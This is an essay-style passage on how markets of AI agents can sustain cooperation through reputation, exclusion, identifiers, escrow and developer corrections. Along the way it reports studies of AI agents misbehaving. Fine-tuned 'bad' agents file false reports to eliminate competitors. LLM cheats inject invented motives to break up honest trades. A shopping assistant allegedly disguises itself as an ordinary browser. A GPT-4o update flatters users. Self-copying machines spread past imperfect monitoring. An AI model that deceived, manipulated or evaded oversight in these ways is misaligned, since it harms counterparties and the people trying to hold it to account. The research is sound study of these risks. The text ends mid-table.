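In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller that cheats loses all its customers because they all hear about the cheating. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studies what happens when agents keep changing partners and may know much less. He gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each agent knows only its own experience. He also proves that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with the agent's behaviour according to a fixed rule.

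What economists call contagion can sustain cooperation without labels. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how a player that sees anyone defect starts defecting against everyone. The first defector's victim defects against its next partner, who then does the same, and the number of defectors can double every round. Among 1,000 agents, a single defection could end all cooperation in ten rounds. This prospect deters a rational agent from defecting first.

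However, the economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1994 that one "crazy" player who always defects would ruin the arrangement. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that if players are anonymous and each has a fixed chance of being a type that always defects, cooperation all but disappears as the population grows, however patient the players are. When many players already defect, one more makes almost no difference to how the others behave, so a rational player may as well defect too. A market with thousands of AI agents will probably contain some that are faulty or malicious, which would make contagion useless.

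Labels do better, even if they show only part of a player's history. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) let each player see a few of its partner's past actions, and assume that a small fraction of players follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. When players judge a partner only by the actions they see, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. If the reverse is true, cooperation can last. Players then cooperate if they see no defections in their partner's record, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more.

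The file-swapping game is exactly on the border between games where cooperation can last and games where it can't, because an agent gains 2 by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects. If sending a proper file to a defector left an agent with −2 instead of −1, defecting against a defector would gain 3, and cooperation could last.

Heller and Mohlin also find that records can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if they show only how a player treated partners who cooperated. Players in these models have to play whoever they meet, so they can punish a cheat only by defecting, which an ordinary record would count against them. An agent that can refuse to deal with a cheat avoids this problem, provided that others don't treat refusals as a bad sign.

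Group size affects which of these methods is available. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, write that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups, where members can observe each other's conduct accurately. In large groups, people know less about one another, and cooperation may have to rely on contagion. Their examples of cooperation include the medieval Maghribi traders, who did business through agents overseas.

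### Partner choice among learning agents

An early experiment suggested that agents with purely selfish goals could learn to shun defectors without being told to. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. In each episode, every agent picked a partner after seeing only each candidate's last action, then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with that partner.

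The agents went through four phases. At first they chose partners badly and learned to defect. From about 2,500 episodes they got better at finding cooperators, and cheated them. But cooperators now played more often because more agents chose them as partners, and with enough random experimentation some agents learned that cooperating could benefit them. From about 5,000 episodes agents began to retaliate against defectors, and after about 15,000 most of them cooperated. Most had learned a form of tit-for-tat, treating a partner the way that partner had treated its previous one. Agents paired at random instead learned to defect and never stopped.

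The rules helped cooperators somewhat. An agent could not refuse a partner that picked it, but the worst payoff in this version of the game was 0, the same as for not playing. A popular cooperator therefore lost nothing when a cheat picked it, whereas in the file-swapping game it would lose 1 each time.

An agent could also easily manipulate the public record by cooperating once to attract a partner and then cheating it, as *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out. In the paper's experiments, agents could also give up some of their own reward to punish a partner, and this promoted cooperation more effectively when combined with partner choice and reputation.

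Better information doesn't always help cooperators. Son and colleagues repeated the partner-choice experiment with a different learning method and, in some runs, told agents which individual they were facing as well as what it had recently done. When the record covered only one past action, adding identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of encounters. Defectors had learned which agents retaliated and which cooperated unconditionally, and they targeted the unconditional cooperators. With records of five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was back above 50% and no longer statistically distinguishable from the runs without identities. In the exclusion condition, every cooperator refuses the defectors it spots, but in a real population some may not, and defectors can look for them.

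Language models may not respond to the prospect of future trade as these theories assume. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed (50%) than when they stayed the same (28%). Gemma's cooperation rate fell the most, from 93% to 88%.

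*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports similar rigidity in a game where a group shares the cost of averting a common loss. The models played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste of money, but none of the models stopped contributing. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

These results differ from those of Tewolde and colleagues, whose models cooperated far more when they met the same partner again. The prompts may partly explain the difference. But if an agent does not adjust to the loss of future trade, threatening it with exclusion will not improve its behaviour. Exclusion would then have to work through selection, with users or developers replacing agents that lose business.

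There is less evidence on how language models choose partners. The players in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) could end a match and move on to another opponent, but the study did not look closely at partner choice.

### An AI that cannot defect

Cooperators would not need a partner's record if they could see that the partner's AI agent was unable to cheat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu) models a human population in which demand for such an agent leads to its own disappearance. Each person chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both sides see which AI the other has chosen before they act.

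Some people are selfish and care only about their own payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation. With the file-swapping payoffs and b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them and cheating a cooperator is worth 5, so they would like to cooperate. But nobody can tell who is selfish.

Without a moral AI, a conditional cooperator will take the risk only if the chance that the other side cooperates is at least

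(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = 2/3

If conditional cooperators make up less than two-thirds of the population, everyone defects and earns 1.

A moral AI lowers this threshold. A conditional cooperator who adopts one gets 6 on meeting another conditional cooperator, who sees the constraint and cooperates in return. On meeting a selfish person, she gets −1. If nobody else has adopted a moral AI, this gamble beats the 1 she would get from mutual defection when the share of conditional cooperators is above

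(P − S) / (R + b − S) = 2/7

or about 29%. Ao and Wu use a milder example in which the sucker's payoff is 0, and their thresholds are 1/2 and 1/6.

Between the two thresholds, the moral AI brings about cooperation that would not otherwise happen, but its users earn less from their interactions than non-users do. Suppose half of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 60% of them adopt the moral AI. The rest keep an unconstrained AI because they can already cooperate with anyone who has a moral one while protecting themselves against everyone else. Leaving aside the extra benefit, adopters earn 1 on average, the remaining conditional cooperators earn 1.6, and selfish people earn 2.2 because they cheat every adopter they meet.

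Selection therefore pushes the share of conditional cooperators from 50% down towards 29%, where adoption reaches zero and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start, but half the population would still have been conditional cooperators.

Ao and Wu then relax the assumption that people always see which AI the other side uses. If they see it only with probability ρ, the adoption threshold becomes

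(P − S) / (ρ(R + b − S))

At ρ = 0.8 it rises from 29% to about 36%. A moral AI that the other side can't see still leaves its user open to cheating but persuades nobody to cooperate, so it goes out of use sooner and more conditional cooperators are left when selection stops. Ao and Wu prove this only for fairly high values of ρ, above 3/7 with these payoffs.

A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. If a moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, and others know this but can't tell when it happens, the threshold falls to about 27%. Others still trust the constraint enough to cooperate, and the user can sometimes protect herself against a selfish partner. This makes the AI more attractive, so it stays in use longer and selection against conditional cooperators goes further. The result holds only for small failure rates, because others wouldn't trust a constraint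 that often failed.

So far, everyone has had to deal with whoever they met. Ao and Wu also let people refuse a deal after seeing the other side's AI, though they can't then look for another partner. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI, refuses anyone who has not, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would be refused by everyone and earn 0, assuming again that a refused deal yields 0. Selfish people and conditional cooperators now earn the same, so selection no longer disfavours the cooperators.

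The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because people may have good reason not to use it. Take again the population in which half are conditional cooperators and 60% of those have adopted the moral AI. Of the people with an unconstrained AI, two in seven are conditional cooperators who will cooperate with an adopter. Dealing with someone with an unconstrained AI is therefore worth 2/7 × 6 − 5/7 × 1 = 1 to the adopter on average. That is more than the 0 she would get by refusing, so she accepts, and selfish people go on cheating her. Without the extra benefit, her average payoff from these deals is about 0.14, while two people with unconstrained AIs earn 1 each by defecting on one another.

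Conditional cooperators can earn less than selfish people even when they refuse to deal with defectors. In another equilibrium, all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI and turn away everyone else, while selfish people trade among themselves. With these payoffs, selfish people earn more if conditional cooperators make up between one-seventh and one-quarter of the population. At 20%, conditional cooperators earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and selfish people earn 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. One-quarter is also the share that cooperators need in the exclusion condition when they spot every defector. Below it, they have too few partners of their own kind to make up for the trade they turn down.

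Ao and Wu do not say which of these equilibria a population would reach. The favourable one requires nearly everyone to expect that others will refuse an unconstrained AI. If one person starts refusing while others still accept such AIs, she gives up deals she would rather have made and barely affects the people she refuses.

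## How defectors are identified and shut out

In Ao and Wu's model, people can usually see whether the other side's AI is able to cheat, but in most markets an agent can judge its partner only by past conduct. Suppose a selling agent takes payment for a data file and sends junk. Before other buyers can shun the seller, the victim has to notice that the file is junk, work out which agent sent it and record this. The other buyers then have to see the record and act on it.

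If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the market catches 59% of defectors. The exclusion condition would then require cooperators to make up about 60% of the population, compared with 31% if they spotted 90% of defectors. If each step works 80% of the time, the market catches 33%, and no share of cooperators is large enough to meet the condition.

### Where the steps break

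A buyer will notice a junk file on opening it but may never discover that a market report contains invented figures. Even a judge with access to an agent's actions will miss some violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used a language model to judge whether simulated agents had broken written rules. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, and the cheaper judge tended to miss violations rather than report false ones.

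The victim may also blame the wrong party, since it may see only an account name. If buyers blame the model for a fault in one user's prompt, honest users of the same model also lose trade.

Victims don't always report being cheated. In the early years of eBay, users hesitated to leave negative comments because the other side might retaliate in kind. One buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid, along with a request not to complain. Even an honest report may have no effect if the cheat's prices are low enough that buyers ignore it.

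### Returning under a new name

Exclusion also fails if a banned agent can return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among internet users, who could change their names with a few keystrokes. They describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and banned her, she joined other groups and told different stories. A banned AI agent can return with even less effort, because its user can copy it and register the copy under a new name.

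In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good, and newcomers replace them.

Players who have to keep their names can sustain cooperation with a mild rule, under which they defect only against someone who broke the rule in the previous round. But if name changes are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return in the next round as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

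Making newcomers "pay their dues" removes this advantage. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects against it with probability d. The newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α and loses 2 if that player defects, so it earns 1 − 2d(1 − α) on average. An established player earns 1 + αd, because it sometimes meets a newcomer it can exploit. A cheat who changes names therefore gives up d(2 − α) in the next round, provided it is still in the market, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating doesn't pay if

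d(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to exploit at least 58% of the newcomers they meet (d ≥ 0.58). Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. The average loss per player per round is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. That is about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation if a tenth leave, and 14% if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better. The same reasoning applies if a few players are malicious.

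The condition can't hold if more than about 38% of players leave each round, because d can't exceed 1. Agents that a user starts for a single errand and then shuts down would leave at a rate well above that. A market could still hold them to account if the name belonged to the user, who stays longer.

Dues take many forms. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. A new purchasing agent might have to pay in advance.

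An entry fee for each new name has the same effect as dues. If the operator shares the money among current players, nobody loses on average, but players who leave early don't earn their fee back. If the operator keeps it, the fee may shut out honest players while failing to deter rich cheats. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. The fee would have to be above 100 to stop a rich player from cheating, but a poor player who stays for the average ten rounds earns only about 10.

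A deposit is cheaper for honest agents because they get it back. But they still have to raise the money first, and some authority has to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick note that internet users often distrust such authorities.

They propose instead an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who the person is, then signs the identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature also appears on the letter. Other players learn that this person can't return under a second identifier of the same kind, but not who the person is. Players defect against anyone who lacks such an identifier, so everyone has a reason to get one.

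The identifier would have to be tied to the person or firm behind an AI agent, since anyone can copy software. This would shut out honest users who lack accepted identity documents. A dishonest firm might still get a new identity by registering another company.

### False reports

A reputation system is a record of agents' past conduct that others consult before dealing with them. It can also be used against honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulated environments. Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of simulated users. Pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer. Fishing agents took fish from a shared lake whose stock could collapse. The agents had to follow rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards.

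In each environment, half of the agents were good and half were bad. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. The researchers created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. They created other bad agents with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse reports.

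The simplest rule removed an agent after a single report. With fine-tuned bad agents, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments, because the bad agents filed false reports. Nobody had trained or told them to do this. In their reasoning before acting, only the bad agents wrote about using reports to eliminate competitors.

In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing reduces everyone's catch, so even a bad agent gains when the system removes overfishers. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. But when the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, they filed false reports in the fishing environment too, and the system removed most of the agents within three rounds.

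False reports became more frequent when Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the bad agents on more data. Adding competitors made no clear difference, so a less crowded market may offer little protection.

The researchers tried four ways of making reports harder to abuse. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before the system removed anyone. This helped, but an agent whose false report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty. A harsher rule removed any agent whose report failed the check. This deterred false reports but also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

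The other two methods gave each agent a reliability score. In the plain version, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has the score

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent that has lied has a lower score, so others must report the same agent too.

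An agent can exploit this formula by mixing lies with true reports. After ten of each, its score is still 0.52. In the version with escalating penalties, the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. If k is 3, which Ye and Steinhardt use as an example, the same agent's score falls to 0.07.

To compare the methods, the researchers measured what share of rule-breaking agents and what share of innocent agents the system removed. They report most of these rates as curves, and summarise each curve as a number that is 1 if the system does no better than removing agents at random, and higher if it does better. The table gives the results for fine-tuned bad agents and the worst result among all twelve combinations of environment and bad agent.

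| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove on any report** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| **Check each report** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| **Check, and remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| **Reliability scores** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| **Reliability scores, escalating penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

At its best, the improved system wrongly removed half as many innocent agents as the simplest rule while catching the same share of rule-breakers. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked best where bad agents had explicit instructions to lie, because they lied so often that they were soon removed. In the chatbot environment with fine-tuned agents, this method did worse than chance.

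Wrongful removals would matter more in a market with fewer cheats. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents cheat, and a system catches 80% of them while wrongly removing 5% of the honest agents. It removes 80 cheats and 495 honest agents. Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's populations were bad, so wrongful removals were a much smaller share of all removals.

Escalating penalties could also become unfair over time. With k at 3, an honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, close to its starting score of 2/3. After 1,000 reports its score is 0.20, because the penalties grow faster than the credit for accurate reports. The experiments were too short for this to happen. They also didn't let removed agents return. In a market where new identities are easy to create, a discredited reporter could come back with the starting score, which is enough to trigger a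 check by itself, so the scores would also need protection against identity resets.

### Reputation and its rivals in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which cheats joined a market in stages. The market began with 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to maximise their own gain. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. After round 50, the researchers added four agents programmed always to cheat, then four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, bringing the cheats to 16 of the 34 agents.

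Agents in all eight conditions could send messages and had a record of how each partner had treated them. The baseline had only these features, and each of the other conditions added an institution. The table shows the average gain per honest agent, summed over rounds.

| | What agents had besides messages and memory | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | A neutral program that completes a trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
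| **Network rewiring** | Public scores, and the right to drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Governance** | A program that warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Baseline** | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | Binding agreements with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Reputation** | Public scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints** | An adjudicator who fines the guilty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
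| **Sanctions** | The right to pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Public scores alone left honest agents worse off than in the baseline. One possible reason is that the formula lowered a cheat's score slowly. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade moved the score only a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0, so a new cheat had to defect seven times in a row before its score fell below 0.5. But honest agents in the reputation condition were already behind before the first cheat arrived, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so part of the gap may be chance.

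Network rewiring is the closest of these to the exclusion in the previous section. With rewiring, honest agents earned almost as much in the last 50 rounds as in the first 50, even though nearly half the agents were cheats by then. In the baseline, honest agents' earnings fell by 11%. Agents could reject offers in every condition, but without rewiring they had to keep the same seven to nine trading partners. Refusing a cheat seems to be more useful when an agent can replace it with a better partner.

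Charges meant to deter false complaints may also deter honest victims from reporting cheats. In the complaints system, an agent had to pay 1 to complain and another 2 if the complaint was invalid. According to Ng and Shen, these charges discouraged agents from complaining at all, so few cheats paid the penalty.

Mediation did best, and it did not require anyone to identify defectors. If both sides asked the mediating program to carry out a trade, neither could take the goods and send nothing back. Agents used the program for 58% of their trades, and nobody defected in the rest. This supports the use of escrow, in which a neutral party holds the goods or money until both sides have delivered. Escrow works for goods that a program can check and hand over, but less well for services whose quality is hard to judge.

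Ng and Shen then attacked the mediation condition with cheats that also ran on a language model. In the strongest attack, the cheats sent private messages that mentioned real trades but added invented motives. They might tell an agent that a partner had dealt with it fairly but was saving its best prices for someone else. The agent could verify the trade but not the motive. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% over the first 50 rounds of the attack, and honest agents' total gains were 13.3% lower than with the simpler cheats. But in the single run of the weakest attack, total gains were 14% higher, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

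### Language models as judges of reputation

Exclusion also depends on how others judge an agent that refuses a partner. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 language models judge refusals. Each of 43,200 short prompts described one person helping another or refusing to, and stated the model's earlier opinion of the person in need. The model then had to label the person who helped or refused as good or bad.

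Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about how to treat a bad person. Pires and colleagues calculated how much cooperation each of the four simplest rules for making these judgements would produce among 100 people who all used it. They assumed that the recipient of help gained five times what the helper lost, that people made occasional errors, and that everyone had the same opinion of each person.

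| | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Share of encounters with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | bad | good | 96% |
| **Simple standing** | good | good | 75% |
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | 51% |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | 24% |

Image scoring discourages exclusion because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector damages its own reputation. Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger ones were generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

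The ranking changes if people form opinions privately. Suppose Ann refuses to deal with Bob because she thinks he is a cheat, while Carl thinks Bob is honest. If Carl follows stern judging, he now considers Ann bad and refuses to deal with her. Someone who trusts Ann then considers Carl bad, and the disagreement spreads. Llama 3.3 70B's judgements led to almost no cooperation when opinions were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements were close to image scoring, which ignores what anyone thinks of the person in need, so they sustained a moderate amount of cooperation whether opinions were private or shared.

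A market could avoid this problem by keeping one shared record, but this would give more power to whoever controls it. Using the same model everywhere might not be enough. Many of the models changed their verdicts depending on the situation described, and nearly all were influenced to some degree by the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. Two copies of a model that read different accounts of the same trade could therefore disagree about who was at fault.

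Telling a model to promote cooperation can also backfire. When Pires and colleagues added this goal to the prompt, the models they tested moved towards image scoring and became more likely to condemn people who refuse to help cheats. The models were judging people rather than AI agents. They all date from early 2025 or before, so current models may judge differently. The calculations also assume that everyone adopts a single model's verdict.

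### Amazon and the shopping agents

A gatekeeper is a platform, merchant or payment network that decides which agents may take part in a market. It can block an agent without persuading other traders to do the same. It may also block agents for reasons unrelated to cheating, as Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity illustrates.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customer accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, then resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity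 has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

The case depended on whether the assistant's actions could be attributed to Perplexity. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that this made Perplexity responsible for what the assistant did. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address, and pointed out that its own servers never contacted Amazon's.

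On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with Perplexity and lifted the ban. It held that under the federal law against computer hacking, the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Platforms still have other means of keeping agents out, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* mentions terms of service and technical barriers.

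Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint based on contract law rather than hacking law. By 1 December, the trial judge had cut parts of it but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

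On 20 September, Amazon also began using technical barriers to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

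These objections are mostly about authorisation, though failing to identify an agent as such is also a matter of conduct. Amazon's reported complaints do not include failing to pay or cheating sellers. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep such agents out, however well they behave. It complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and Perplexity says Amazon objects to them because they can't see its advertising.

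Blocking agents for lack of permission could reward those that disguise themselves. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, while one that passes for a person using Chrome may get through. If users prefer whichever agent can shop everywhere, the disguised one will gain users. Disguise doesn't always work, though. Amazon blocked Muse, which Amazon says did not identify itself. A gatekeeper that admitted agents if they identified themselves and followed its rules would give developers a better reason to be open.

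The Muse block also covers only one product, so it isn't evidence of how well exclusion removes cheats from a market. Measuring that would require platforms' own figures on how many agents they removed, for what conduct, and how many returned under other names.

### Credentials and work histories

Payment networks could solve part of the attribution problem by requiring each agent to carry a cryptographic credential that proves who authorised it and how much it may spend. A merchant could then trace a disputed order to a person or firm. But a selling agent with a valid credential could still send junk, because the credential would prove only authorisation. To stop this, the network would also have to withdraw credentials from agents that drew too many complaints, and it would then face the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt studied.

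An AI company whose assistant shops for users could exclude merchants that defraud customers, or favour merchants that pay it a commission. If it does both, other traders learn little about a merchant's honesty when it is missing from the results.

A marketplace where people hire agents could display each agent's completed jobs and disputes. Agents would then need a good record to get well-paid work, and new agents would start with cheap or closely supervised jobs. But the record is attached to the agent's name rather than to the software that determines its behaviour, so an owner could build up a good record, then switch to a cheaper model or sell the name to someone who intends to cheat. Buyers would keep trusting the old record until enough of them had lost money.

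## When developers correct or withdraw a defecting agent

A developer can improve thousands of agents by changing their software. Suppose a shopping agent has started to claim refunds for goods that arrived intact. Merchants have to learn to refuse its copies one by one, but the developer can change every copy that runs on its own computers. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication relies on developers making such corrections. Whether they do depends largely on how much the behaviour harms them.

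### What a developer can change

The quickest way to correct a defecting agent is to change its system prompt. For example, an instruction to claim refunds only for missing or damaged goods takes effect in the next conversation. But the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the old behaviour may return when a user's instructions conflict with it. It also won't carry over to the next model unless someone copies it into that model's prompt.

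A developer can also restrict the agent's tools, for example by requiring the user to approve each refund claim. This removes the opportunity to cheat but not the tendency, so the false claims may start again if the developer lifts the restriction or forgets to impose it on the next model.

Retraining changes the weights, so every copy of the new version carries the change. Developers also reuse training data and grading methods, so later models can inherit the change. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of that model's better behaviour to changes in both its pretraining data and how the company graded its answers during reinforcement learning. However, retraining may suppress a behaviour only in situations that resemble the training examples.

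Withdrawing a model removes that variant from the population, provided the developer runs all the copies. An older version brought back in its place may never have had the fault, but a new one trained on much the same data may develop it again.

OpenAI used two of these remedies within days in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. By the company's account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the formal evaluations and user trials looked good, so OpenAI released the update. Two days later it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours,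 and it did not bring the update back.

### When a correction pays

The shopping agent's false claims please its users, who keep more of their money, and this brings the developer extra business worth G. Correcting the agent would cost K, which includes engineers' time, computing power and delays to other work. If the claims come to light, which happens with probability d, the developer loses L through fines, compensation or departing customers. A developer that considers only its own returns will correct the agent when

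d × L > G + K

Suppose d is 0.3, G is 2 and K is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 2.5. If L is 5, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1.5, so the developer keeps the agent as it is. If L is 10, the expected loss is 3, so the developer corrects it. The developer switches from keeping the agent to correcting it when L rises above about 8.3.

Lowering K has a limited effect because the developer still gives up G by correcting the agent. Even with K at zero, a correction would be worth making only if L were above 6.7. With L at 5, d would have to be above 0.4.

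Corrections can also fail. If a correction has only a 50% chance of removing the behaviour and L = 10, success would avoid an expected loss of 3 but give up a gain of 2. The attempt is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is exactly what it costs. The attempt may instead teach the agent to make false claims that are harder to spot. If d drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss drops from 3 to 1, which is less than the gain. The developer is then better off than before, and the agent still cheats merchants.

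L covers only the developer's own loss. Suppose the merchants lose 20 in total and the developer would lose 5 if caught. Under the rule, the developer would carry on, although the merchants' loss is far greater than the 2.5 it would save. If a liability law made the developer pay a sixth of the merchants' losses whenever the claims came to light, L would rise to about 8.3 and the developer would be indifferent between correcting the agent and carrying on. If the share were any larger, the developer would do better to correct the agent.

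Insurance could have a similar effect earlier if an insurer that expected to cover such claims charged more for agents with a record of them. Market exclusion also contributes to L. When merchants block an agent, its users can buy less with it, and some will switch to another developer's product.

The GPT-4o case was easy under this rule. Flattery appears in the text users read, so d was close to 1. The previous version was ready to use, which kept K low, and the people affected were OpenAI's own customers. A merchant that loses money to somebody else's shopping agent has much less leverage over the developer, because it has no subscription to cancel.

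### How hidden behaviour spreads through ordinary profit-seeking

The rule assumes that the developer knows what its agent does. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study a market in which firms may buy machines without knowing what the machines do. The firms want only profit and break no rules. People also control the electricity, so they can switch off any machine.

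Each firm in the model runs one machine, made up of hardware and the software that controls it. The firm chooses how much electricity to supply. The software divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, and copies its own code onto every new machine. Software of type h makes h new machines first and turns the remaining output into consumer goods. Consumers do best when h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself once and the rest of its output goes to them.

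Now a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1. If buyers can't tell the types apart, the faulty machines sell at the normal price and get the normal amount of electricity. Each makes 1.1 copies of itself, while a normal machine makes one. While they are still rare, each faulty machine has about 117 descendants after 50 generations. No firm has reason to object, since a machine that makes more machines gives it more to sell. Ely and Szentes prove that the only outcome no further type can invade is one where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

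If buyers can see each machine's type, prices can contain the fault. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. Their copies then earn the owner nothing, and the software makes copies before any consumer goods, so the owner loses money by giving a machine enough electricity to make more than one copy. The faulty type therefore cannot spread. But if every type sold at the same price, faulty machines would spread as before, even though buyers could see the difference.

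The main result concerns monitoring that is good but imperfect. Buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine's parent made, with an error of up to a in either direction. A normal parent makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1 + a. Even if buyers scrap every machine whose parent's reading is higher than that, the faulty type multiplies in each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less. The table works this out for a = 0.05, assuming that errors become steadily rarer towards the limit (a triangular distribution).

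| Extra copies per machine | Share of offspring scrapped | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.02% | +0.08% |
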